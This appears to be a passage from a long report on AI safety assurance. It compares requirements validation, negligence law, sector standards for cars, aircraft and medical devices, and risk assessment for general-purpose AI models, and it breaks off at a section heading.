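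One example is a learned system that US healthcare providers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. The developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the system systematically underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. This was a failure of requirements validation, and somebody with no understanding of neural networks could have found it by asking whether cost measures need.

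Conventional software can also recognize when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them. The difference from a learned system is that Volkswagen's engineers wrote that function, and investigators could find it in the code.

So the reply rebuts much of what people say about AI. Incomplete requirements are an old problem, and a developer who has done no hazard analysis for a medical product cannot excuse the omission by saying that neural networks are mysterious. The reply also suggests a partial solution. Engineers may be unable to specify the pedestrian detector, but they can still specify requirements for the car, limit the conditions in which it drives, and add a simpler guard that brakes for any large object ahead, whether or not it is a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend architectures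 of this sort. They are scathing about the usual alternative, adjusting the AI model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Two differences remain, and Shaw herself insists on the first.

 

She argues that uncertainty in conventional systems usually surrounds a mechanism that people understand. A sensor may be noisy or an input may vary, but engineers can calculate what the program will do with it. In a learned system the mechanism itself is a statistical prediction, so assurances about its results can only be probabilistic. Shaw cites Philip Koopman's argument that this breaks the usual sequence of development, in which engineers refine requirements step by step and check each step against the one before.

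The other difference is that a gap in a written specification can be found by reading and fixed by adding a rule. The specification for the 737 MAX did not cover a faulty sensor, but a reviewer could have read it and asked about sensors. Once investigators had found the omission, engineers could write the missing rule and check that the software followed it. Developers who find that a detector misses wheelchair users can add images and retrain, but they then have to test again to see whether the fault has gone and whether another has appeared, and they have no text they can read to find out what the network now treats as a person.

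If a product has a fixed task, a well-designed system around the learned component can make up for much of the lack of a checkable specification. A general-purpose model sold to everyone has no such system until a customer builds one, so the objection still mostly applies to it.

Shaw suggests replacing the all-or-nothing specification with what she calls a *credential*, a list of entries that each give a property, its value, the degree of confidence in that value and where the value came from. For the pedestrian detector, one entry might be that it misses fewer than one in a thousand wheelchair users in daylight, with moderate confidence, based on 3,000 labelled images from two cities. An auditor could check the images, the count and the labels. A customer in a third city, or one who drives at night, would have reason to ask for more evidence.

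## Reasonable care as a legal test of what developers do

Even with a credential of the kind Shaw proposes, someone would still have to decide whether a developer whose detector missed one wheelchair user in a thousand had done enough. If a person is hurt, that decision may fall to a court. English and American courts have made such decisions under the law of *negligence* for almost two centuries, in cases about haystacks, barges and surgery, often when nobody had written down beforehand what the defendant was supposed to do. A defendant is negligent if it falls below the *standard of care*, the level of caution the law expects of a person or company, and thereby causes harm.

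### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much painkiller to give a sick child, and the answer is ten times too high. The child ends up in hospital, and the family sues the model's developer for negligence. In an American court, they must show that duty, breach, causation and harm are each more likely than not. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) examines how all four apply to AI.

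Duty is seldom in dispute, because modern courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. Some courts might still find that a developer who releases a model for free owes no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen. A developer breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, for example by never testing the model on children's doses.

Causation has two parts. First, the injury must not have been going to happen anyway, so the claim fails if dose tests would have missed this error. Second, the connection between the carelessness and the injury must not be too remote. Courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, so blaming a user's malicious prompt might not protect a developer. Choi thinks the developer has a stronger argument if somebody else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. He gives little weight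 to the excuse that the model is unpredictable. If the developer should have foreseen the general kind of harm, it does not matter that nobody foresaw exactly how it would happen.

Bodily injury and property damage count as harm, but lost profits or distress alone often do not. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may be fined but is not liable for negligence.

A court starts from one hazard that has already hurt somebody and asks which precautions would have dealt with it, so it avoids the open-ended search for hazards that the developer of a general-purpose model faces. The disadvantage is hindsight, since the danger of a wrong dose, for example, looks obvious once a child is in hospital.

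### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide which precautions a careful person takes. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

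B < P × L

Suppose the guard from the previous section, which makes a driverless car brake for any large object ahead, costs $300 per car. Suppose also that hitting a pedestrian counts as a loss of $10 million, and that the guard lowers the chance of this happening during the car's life from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000. The expected loss falls from $1,000 to $250, a saving of $750 for $300, so the manufacturer ought to fit the guard. A second guard that cost $200 and lowered the chance to 1 in 50,000 would save only another $50, so a manufacturer could leave it out without being careless. P in the formula is the reduction in risk that a precaution brings, because few precautions remove a risk entirely.

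All three quantities are hard to estimate for a general-purpose model. The burden includes engineers' time and the useful answers that other parents lose when a filter blocks medical questions, and nobody has a figure for what those answers are worth. The loss can range from an embarrassing email to many deaths.

The probability is the hardest of the three to estimate. Suppose a company is considering a $100,000 precaution against a misuse that would do $500 million of damage. If the precaution lowers the chance of that misuse by one in a thousand, it is worth $500,000 and the company should take it. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it is worth only $500. No company has released enough models to know from experience which case it is in, and the tests described in the previous section do not measure the reduction either.

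Hand conceded in a later opinion that only one of his three factors, the burden of care, can ever be put in numbers, and often not even that. Judges rarely give juries the formula. They ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors can usually answer without numbers because they know something about wet floors and speeding cars. Jurors have no comparable experience of training a language model, so they will depend on expert witnesses, who may disagree.

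### The reasonable person and the profession

Courts usually judge care by asking what a *reasonable person* would have done. Law teachers commonly trace this test to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837 retold in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026). There was no written standard for stacking hay, but the defendant's neighbours knew how to do it and repeatedly warned him that his haystack might catch fire. He thought it would not, but it did, and the fire damaged buildings nearby. His sincere opinion was no defence, because the court compared him with a person of ordinary prudence.

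By the same reasoning, Choi says, a court would expect an unpaid hobbyist who trains models to know what any reasonably prudent AI modeller knows. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, but modellers would not have to adopt research that is not yet established among practitioners.

Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers had missed storm warnings. Some tug crews carried radios at the time, but no general custom required them. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, still held the owners negligent, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A court could in principle find that the whole AI industry had lagged in the same way.

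Doctors and lawyers must instead meet a standard of *customary care*, under which a jury may decide only whether they departed from their profession's accepted practice, not whether that practice is reasonable. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, stresses that this standard is not inherently higher or lower than the ordinary one, since a profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would. If the profession is divided, a doctor who follows a respectable minority school meets the standard even if most colleagues disapprove. Expert witnesses normally have to testify to what the custom is, unless the mistake is obvious to anyone.

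Choi thinks courts should defer to an occupation in this way when its practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes happen even when they are competent, and society cannot do without the service. Without this deference, jurors might blame a surgeon for every patient who dies.

### What software engineers never agreed on

Programmers seem to meet these conditions. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) opens with the Boeing 737 MAX. It was easy to say that the software had failed, and Boeing could reply that it had followed the certification process. Judging whether the people who wrote the software had acted properly was much harder, because legal scholars had never settled what reasonable care means for a software developer.

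Choi's other example is a phone app for reporting results from the 2020 Iowa Democratic caucuses. A small team built it in under two months, without independent testing, and it broke down on caucus night. Critics called this careless. The developers answered that the app was basically a calculator and that they had put in a proportionate effort. Neither side could point to an agreed practice to settle the matter. Choi concludes that courts should treat software developers as professionals, but when he wrote, every court asked to apply the malpractice standard to them had refused.

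Choi expects AI developers to agree more easily than developers of ordinary software. In ordinary software, somebody has chosen the purpose of every line, and two teams can build the same product in different ways. AI developers mostly take existing software, choose a network design and a few settings that have worked before, collect data and start the training, so an expert has fewer decisions to examine. Choi also considers AI testing more orderly. Developers can hold back part of the data to measure errors. And since a neural network computes a smooth function, its output on one input is evidence of how it will handle similar inputs, whereas an ordinary program can fail on one input even if it works on similar ones.

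The argument about testing is weaker than the argument about methods. Smoothness does not help a tester notice that a group, such as wheelchair users, is missing from the data. Choi acknowledges that test data may not represent the world and that the open-ended output of generative systems is much harder to validate. Agreement about methods also leaves the legal question open, because two companies can train their models in nearly the same way and disagree completely about how much testing is enough before release. In his Lawfare article, Choi notes that the main American guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment".

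### Strict liability as a way round the question

Under *strict liability* a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so nobody has to define care. In *AI Malpractice* Choi recommends this rule for AI in the near term, using early aviation as his model. In 1938 an influential summary of American law classed flying as ultrahazardous because aircraft were hard to control, crashes did serious harm, and air travel was not yet common or essential. Flying later became ordinary and safer, and the strict rule faded. Choi judged in early 2024 that AI was not yet essential either, so its makers had not earned special deference. This premise will date faster than his others because it depends on how much people rely on AI.

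Supporters of strict liability also argue that it uses what developers know. A company that has to pay for harm regardless of fault will take a cheap precaution it knows about without being told to. Choi objects in the Lawfare article that this works only if developers know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost. If they don't, strict liability merely penalizes releasing AI. That may suit people who think AI is not ready for the public, but it produces no knowledge about safer practice. He adds that courts have generally retreated from strict liability because they find fault-based rules fairer. Even product liability, which began as a strict regime, now depends largely on what is reasonable.

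Of the two pieces from 2024, the first favours strict liability for now, while the second starts from fault and finds customary care arguably the best fit. I doubt the choice matters as much to developers as to victims. A company that pays for all harm still has to decide which precautions are worth their cost, using the same unknown P. Strict liability makes the company, rather than the court, estimate P, but it cannot make the estimate any better.

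### What courts do with technical standards

If developers had a detailed written standard, they might hope that following it would be enough to show they had taken reasonable care. To see how courts have treated compliance with industry standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that discuss such standards and liability, read the results, and kept 107 cases about such things as ladders, forklifts, power lines and cars. They then gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro their case summaries and a detailed outline, and used it to look for further patterns and write a first draft of the survey for Hurwitz to revise.

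The article presents its result as a set of categories rather than statistics, and its sample leaves out the many disputes that end without a reported decision. The way it was drafted is also a reason to check its details. One footnote combines the names of two unrelated cases, from Pennsylvania and New York, and attributes the result to a court in Michigan. The main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that a violation is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. This finding is more reliable because it agrees with the standard reference works on American tort law.

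A standard's value as evidence depends heavily on what a party wants it to prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008) the plaintiffs could use a standard published after the product was made, because it helped show that a safer design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) a standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. Courts also consider whom a standard addresses, and several have refused to apply workplace safety rules to a manufacturer because those rules bind employers.

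Legislatures can give a standard more force. Breaking a specific safety statute, such as one requiring headlights at night, can establish carelessness without further argument, though obeying it seldom establishes reasonable care. Lawmakers have written exceptions, such as a Michigan law that shielded the makers of federally approved drugs from liability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that companies following approved standards meet its requirements, but Hurwitz and Lu point out that this presumption does not automatically carry over to claims for damages.

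They expect courts to be at least as cautious about AI standards. An industry custom deserves respect when it reflects lessons from many accidents, and AI standards are appearing before people have learned those lessons. Courts will therefore use these standards mainly as evidence, for instance to show that a precaution was feasible or that an expert's method is sound. A company's own policies may matter just as much. If a company increases a risk by departing from its published safety practice, a plaintiff can use the departure against it. The behaviour documents of OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore play a legal role even if neither company intended it.

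### California's attempt to write it down

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive AI models. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol and, as Choi quotes it, to "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance", but legislators changed the phrase partly because reasonable care has a long history in the courts.

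Opponents complained that this history was of little use to them because no court had decided what reasonable care means in training a large model. They argued that a company could not know whether it had complied until after a disaster. Developers who publish their models for anyone to modify were especially worried about being held responsible for what others did with them.

Supporters replied that the duty already existed. Choi likewise observes that courts can hear negligence claims against AI developers without a statute. The bill also listed factors for courts to consider, such as the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies. These factors were relevant but not conclusive. Hurwitz and Lu describe courts as already treating standards in much the same way.

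The reply works for lawsuits after an injury. It works less well for the bill's other purpose, guiding developers and their auditors before anything went wrong. An auditor can check whether a company followed its protocol, but can't tell from the word "reasonable" whether the protocol was good enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly on other grounds. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, instead requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks.

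### Two early cases

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a company that offers chatbots as companions after her 14-year-old son took his own life. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. She alleged that the harm was foreseeable and that the company had failed to build in protection for minors. In May 2025 the court declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let the main claims proceed.

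At trial, the court would have had to decide what care a company owes to a teenager who confides in its product, in an industry so small that a handful of firms set the custom. But Hurwitz and Lu cite reports from January 2026 that the case settled in mediation before trial, on undisclosed terms and subject to the court's approval. By then the company had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuit may have contributed to that change, but it produced no ruling for other developers to follow.

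*Benavides v. Tesla* did reach a jury. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her companion. The plaintiffs alleged defective design and warnings, so this was a product liability case, but the outcome depended on similar questions about what Tesla should have foreseen and prevented.

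Tesla wanted to show the jury SAE J3016, an industry document that sorts driving automation into levels, because at Autopilot's level the driver must supervise the car at all times. The judge allowed it over the plaintiffs' objection. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless held Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay more than $240 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. The document could explain what drivers were supposed to do, but the jury still had to consider whether Tesla had done enough about drivers who would not supervise the car, and whether the name "Autopilot" had encouraged them not to.

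### When vagueness helps

A precise rule written for tugboats before radio would have omitted radios. The open wording of the negligence test let Hand require them as soon as they were available and useful, without waiting for the trade or the legislature. Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar development with X-rays. Many doctors in the 1890s considered them a toy, but courts began to admit them as evidence, and surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only for their own protection. Medical practice became more definite even though the legal standard stayed as vague as before.

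For injuries that are fairly common and easy to recognise, such as wrong doses or car crashes, there is no obvious reason this would not work for AI. Each case would resolve one question about one precaution, and insurers and developers would learn from the results. The process would be slow, and slower still if companies keep settling the most instructive cases out of court. Retraining is another difficulty, because the model a court examines may be several versions behind the one in use.

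The vagueness of "reasonable care" is a defect for anyone who needs to know before release what the test requires, and it is worst where the possible harm is rare and enormous. Juries worked out what reasonable care means on the roads by looking at a great many accidents. Nobody wants to go through the kind of disaster that SB 1047's drafters had in mind to learn what care would have prevented it.

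## Sector standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices

Regulators and standards bodies for cars, aircraft and medical devices write down in advance much of what care requires, so manufacturers do not have to learn it from a jury. These standards were already detailed when learned systems arrived, and they assumed that a specification existed. The people revising them have mostly stopped trying to describe how a learned component should turn an input into an output. Instead, they expect its maker to state where it will operate, what data it will learn from, how often it may be wrong and what will protect people when it is.

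### A pedestrian missed at night

Suppose a driverless car approaches a man in dark clothes crossing an unlit road, and its pedestrian detector fails to report him. Four documents written for the car industry are relevant to this hazard.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the main safety standard for vehicle electronics and covers harm caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in the situation (up to 4) and for how hard it would be for anyone to avoid the harm (up to 3). The standard's table of integrity levels amounts to adding these ratings, with a total of 10 giving level D, the strictest, and 7 giving level A. Hitting a pedestrian at speed rates 3 for severity, and with nobody at the wheel it also rates 3 for difficulty of control. If the car often drives among pedestrians at night, the hazard reaches level D, and dangerous random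 hardware failures must then occur less than about once in 100 million hours.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 will therefore look for things that might break, such as a memory chip that corrupts the image or a program that crashes. But the score may come out below zero even though nothing has broken. The camera may have delivered an accurate picture of a dark road, and the network may have computed exactly the function it learned.

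ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a complement to ISO 26262 for limits in perception, decision-making or the specification itself. Engineers look for *triggering conditions* that expose these limits, such as dark clothing on an unlit road or glare from oncoming headlights. They test known conditions and change the design where the results are poor. They also use driving and simulation to look for unknown conditions, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

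Some of this work needs no knowledge of neural networks. At 90 km/h a car covers 25 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs

25 × 0.5 + 25² / (2 × 6) ≈ 65 metres

to stop. If the headlights reveal a man in dark clothes only at 40 metres, a perfect detector could not save him. At 60 km/h the stopping distance falls to about 32 metres. The engineers can limit the car to that speed on unlit roads or add a thermal camera, and they now have a distance at which the detector has to work.

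ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Chen and colleagues list its additions, including checks on the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and monitoring of the AI's performance on the road. The detector might now have a target of missing at most one in a thousand pedestrians at 40 metres on unlit roads, and a list of the night images needed to train and test it.

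*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) describes a gap between the safety requirements for a car and those for its AI detector. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole vehicle and written its safety requirements. They must then connect these to the requirements for the AI, but the document gives no specific method for doing so. The connection is not simple, because missing a person in one image does no harm if the detector finds them in the next. The miss rate per image is therefore not the probability that the car will hit someone.

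UL 4600, an American standard that reached its third edition in 2023, has its users write a safety case but prescribes no particular method. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that evidence and reasoning must support every claim in the safety case. A manufacturer could leave out the thermal camera if it could show that the headlights were enough. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but assessors need more expertise to understand the argument than to tick off objectives.

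None of the four documents fixes how many missed pedestrians are too many. The maker proposes a figure and defends it.

### Learned components in aircraft

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published its guidance on machine learning in a series of concept papers. Their central idea is *learning assurance*, the planned work that gives confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component will perform well enough on inputs it was not trained on. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain how learning assurance replaces DO-178C's tracing from requirement to code.

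The reviewer instead traces requirements for the component to requirements for its data, and from there to the images the engineers collected, their labels, the training run and the exact version of the network installed in the aircraft. If the network misses signs in the rain, the reviewer can find out whether the training data contained rain, but the tracing still does not reach the network's parameters. Tests on independent data and a calculated limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs replace structural coverage. The developer must also show that the network behaves the same after its transfer from the training computers to the smaller ones on board.

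Under its guidance, EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also accepts only networks that learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before installation. A maker cannot claim a lower level by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for European aviation equipment, are preparing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, with similar limits. According to the committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the draft also leaves out information security and human factors. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, although EUROCAE had listed a target of the end of 2026.

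EASA's rules are not final either. The agency proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reproduces the agency's notice, which leaves generative AI for a later extension. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded. In June, EASA (2026) also released a new draft concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

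The FAA has started with single applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. It has also objected that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and contains too little about the finished component. It wants figures for the component's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of the data. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about ordinary software, but the objection is stronger for machine learning because aviation has decades of experience linking the older practices to safe aircraft and almost no such experience with learning assurance.

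### From a safety target to a number of images

The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is true only if somebody has derived the thresholds from a hazard. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the example of a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

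A camera on the aircraft must pick out the sign from 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react. Braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. The system examines 12 images and raises the alert if the network finds the sign in enough of them.

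A missing alert counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs. Minor failures are allowed once in a thousand flight hours. Within that limit, the safety analysis allows the network to miss signs on 4 in 10,000 flights. Since an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000.

What this means for a single image depends on how the misses are related. Suppose, for illustration, that the system needs the sign in at least six of the 12 images, so that seven misses defeat it. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of no alert is

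P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. This stays below 2 in 10,000 as long as p is no more than about 12%. A rather poor detector would do.

But the 12 images come from little more than a second of taxiing and show nearly the same scene. If low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in all of them. In the extreme case where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 12% per image means the system misses 12% of signs, 600 times the target. A tester therefore has to count encounters with signs. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 varied encounters without a missed alert would support the target.

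A manufacturer can run a test of 15,000 encounters, but not one of three billion hours. EASA says it excludes levels A and B because experience and accepted techniques are lacking. The exclusion also limits learned components to functions whose failure rates can be tested in practice.

### Medical devices that change after approval

Aviation regulators have begun with networks that no longer change. Makers of medical software, however, often want to retrain their networks on data from new patients. In the United States, they normally have to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress authorised an exception for changes made under a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

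A plan has three parts, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. The maker still needs a new application for any change outside the plan, and the device has to keep its intended use.

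The plan for software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs might allow retraining on pictures from two more camera models. Suppose the approved version finds 870 of 1,000 diseased eyes in the test set. A retrained version finds 900, but it finds only 70 of the 100 photographed with an old type of camera, down from 85. If the plan requires only a better total, the maker can release this version to clinics that still use the old camera. A minimum above 70% for each camera would require the maker to try again.

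The plan is useful because somebody sets the pass mark before seeing the results. The plan must also limit repeated attempts. If a test wrongly passes an unimproved version 5% of the time, a company that independently tests 20 such versions has a 64% chance of at least one passing.

Such plans partly solve the problem of retraining, because the regulator and the maker agree in advance on what evidence each new version needs. They depend on an intended use narrow enough for the maker to say which changes it will make and whom they might harm. A plan to make a chatbot more helpful would give the FDA few specific changes to authorise.

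### AMLAS and the shared method

Under all these documents, the maker of a learned component states an operating domain, derives requirements for the data, sets performance targets and adds guards. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, arranges this work in stages, each producing part of the safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to a component that learns by trial and error, and demonstrates the adapted method on a simulated delivery vehicle.

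1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the system and its operating domain and decide which safety requirements fall to the learned component. The vehicle must reach its goal before its battery runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo, and rarely hit an obstacle. The limit of 20 came from a HAZOP study.

2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into terms that developers can train and test for. A pedestrian detector would get limits on misses and false alarms. The vehicle's requirements needed no translation, because the learned component does all the driving.

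3. **Data management.** The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For the pedestrian at night, that means pictures from the same camera as the car's, labels that include people whom a labeller can barely see, enough night scenes, and unlit roads in the rain. The delivery vehicle learns in a simulator, so the simulator has to meet these conditions.

4. **Model learning.** Developers train the component, test it themselves and keep a log of their choices.

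5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the component against the safety requirements.

6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the component in the whole system, try it in realistic scenarios and record its errors.

If a stage fails, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if the verifiers find too many collisions, the developers may need a different simulator.

The collision requirement in this study is badly worded. It gives 0.1 as the probability that the vehicle will not hit the obstacle, so a verifier who read it literally could approve a vehicle that collided on 90% of missions. Presumably it means that at most 10% of missions may end in a collision, which 29 missions without one would support at 95% confidence. The figures illustrate a method in simulation, and nobody proposes them for real roads.

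AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct and leaves the evidence for this to the wider safety case, so it does not guard against mistakes in those requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 makes a similar assumption. Both methods therefore begin after the steps in which, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, the mistakes behind aircraft software failures were made.

Guards can make up for a detector that falls short of its reliability target. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, and the guard, a radar system that brakes for any large object, fails in 1% of those cases. Together they miss one pedestrian in 100,000. The guard's failure rate has to be measured on the cases the detector misses, because heavy rain may weaken both. The guard also needs a limit on false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic sheet may cause a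 collision behind it.

A human supervisor is also a common safeguard. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for giving that person a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to take over, and says that just putting a person in the loop is not enough.

### When the road is open

The National Academies treat training data as a specification that is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. They suggest dividing the operating domain into scenarios and collecting enough data to reach a separate accuracy target in each. Otherwise, training tends to lower accuracy in rare situations to raise it in common ones.

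A catalogue with six factors, such as weather, lighting and type of road, and five values for each has 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Testing each combination on 3,000 labelled examples of pedestrians, enough to support a miss rate of one in a thousand, would take about 47 million examples. Engineers therefore have to merge combinations, which requires them to judge which differences matter.

The car must also detect when it has left its domain. If it is to drive only on motorways by day in good weather, a positioning system can confirm that it is on a motorway, but the car may need a camera and a learned detector to recognise fog, and that detector will make errors. The National Academies recommend "surrounding" the domain with examples of every way to leave it, then choosing a detector setting that catches almost all departures without too many false alarms.

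Even inside its domain, a car will meet objects that were not in its training data, such as a new kind of vehicle, and it must detect that they are new. Networks are unreliable at this because they learn only the features their training task requires. One network that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in features the network never learned to represent, the network will not detect that it is new.

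Engineers can't easily measure how often this happens. Once they collect examples of a new object, they usually train the system on them, so the object is no longer new. They can hold some examples back for testing, but the result applies to future surprises only if they resemble the held-back examples. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use. They also find that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical use.

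Part of their remedy is for the car to drive more cautiously when it is uncertain. If it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and look again, and give the object plenty of room if it might move. This requires the network to produce accurate estimates of its own uncertainty. When it reports 99% confidence about where a pedestrian will walk, it should be right 99% of the time. The rest of the remedy is for the maker to continually collect cases that were unfamiliar to the cars, retrain the network and test it again, which means that some of the specification in a domain like this is written after release.

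Nolte and colleagues doubt that AI causes all of this uncertainty. A hand-written program would also meet objects its developers had not foreseen, and they would also have to monitor it on the road. They think much of the uncertainty comes from the open road, however engineers build the system. AI adds the problems of determining whether the data cover the domain and what the network learned from them. If they are right, some of the difficulty attributed to learned systems comes from the driving task itself, which nobody had managed to specify before.

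### Systems sold without a domain

A driverless car is designed for a known setting, the road, while a general AI system has no such defined setting. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf (2023) argued that developers of general AI systems were borrowing methods from safety engineering without the conditions those methods need to work.

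If dangerous pressure builds up in a chemical plant once a year and people will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the relief system may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. IEC 61508 places this requirement at integrity level 3 of 4 and recommends development methods for that level. This approach requires a tolerable risk, a hazard frequency, and methods that people trust to produce a system of the required quality.

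Khlaaf argued that analysts cannot determine tolerable risk for AI models in this way, because nobody can quantify the models' new and varying failures as engineers quantify those of control equipment. Trusted methods such as program analysis and formal proof also do not carry over to large networks. Integrity levels are based on the assumption that careful design determines behaviour, but a network's design determines how it learns, not what it learns.

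The argument about numbers has weakened for common harms because companies can now draw on records of many conversations. They could use these to estimate how often parents ask a chatbot about painkillers and how often it gives the wrong dose. The argument still holds for rare, large-scale misuse.

Khlaaf also objected to equating safety with *alignment*, which means that a system pursues the goals and values people intend for it. She treats alignment as a system requirement, and safety as a matter of the harm a system may do even while it meets its requirements. For example, a driverless car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. By the same reasoning, a model that followed its company's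 behaviour document perfectly would still need a hazard analysis.

She proposed giving general AI systems operating domains like those of cars. An assessor would describe the application, the users and other people affected, the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics involved (such as age or disability), and the assets at risk. Each intended use would need its own assessment, which she compared with the approval of particular aircraft designs.

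In the painkiller example, a parent without medical training asks a health question about a child, and the answer appears in a chat window with nothing to check it. These details let an analyst work out what happens if the dose is wrong. Khlaaf defines risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, but her paper does not cover how to estimate likelihoods. In her example of biased text from a language model, the likelihood lies anywhere between one in a thousand and one in ten.

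A declared domain also protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. A car can check its position, but a chatbot can't verify that a user is really a pharmacist, and people will ask medical questions of an assistant that a law firm bought for drafting contracts.

A hospital that builds a dosing assistant can deal with much of this. It can restrict access to its own staff, test the assistant on the drugs it stocks, set a maximum error rate and have an ordinary program check every dose against a table of safe limits. But the developer of the underlying model sells it to the hospital, the law firm and the parent. That developer would have to declare a domain so wide that no data could cover it, or exclude uses it cannot prevent.

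## Management standards and the European Union's attempt to make them binding

A developer cannot describe every use customers will find for its model, but an auditor can still examine the developer. A *management-system standard* sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility, make decisions, keep records and correct its mistakes. ISO 9001 does this for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. These are process standards, as DO-178C mostly is, but they cover how an organisation is run and contain far less engineering. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first management-system standard for AI.

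### What a certificate covers

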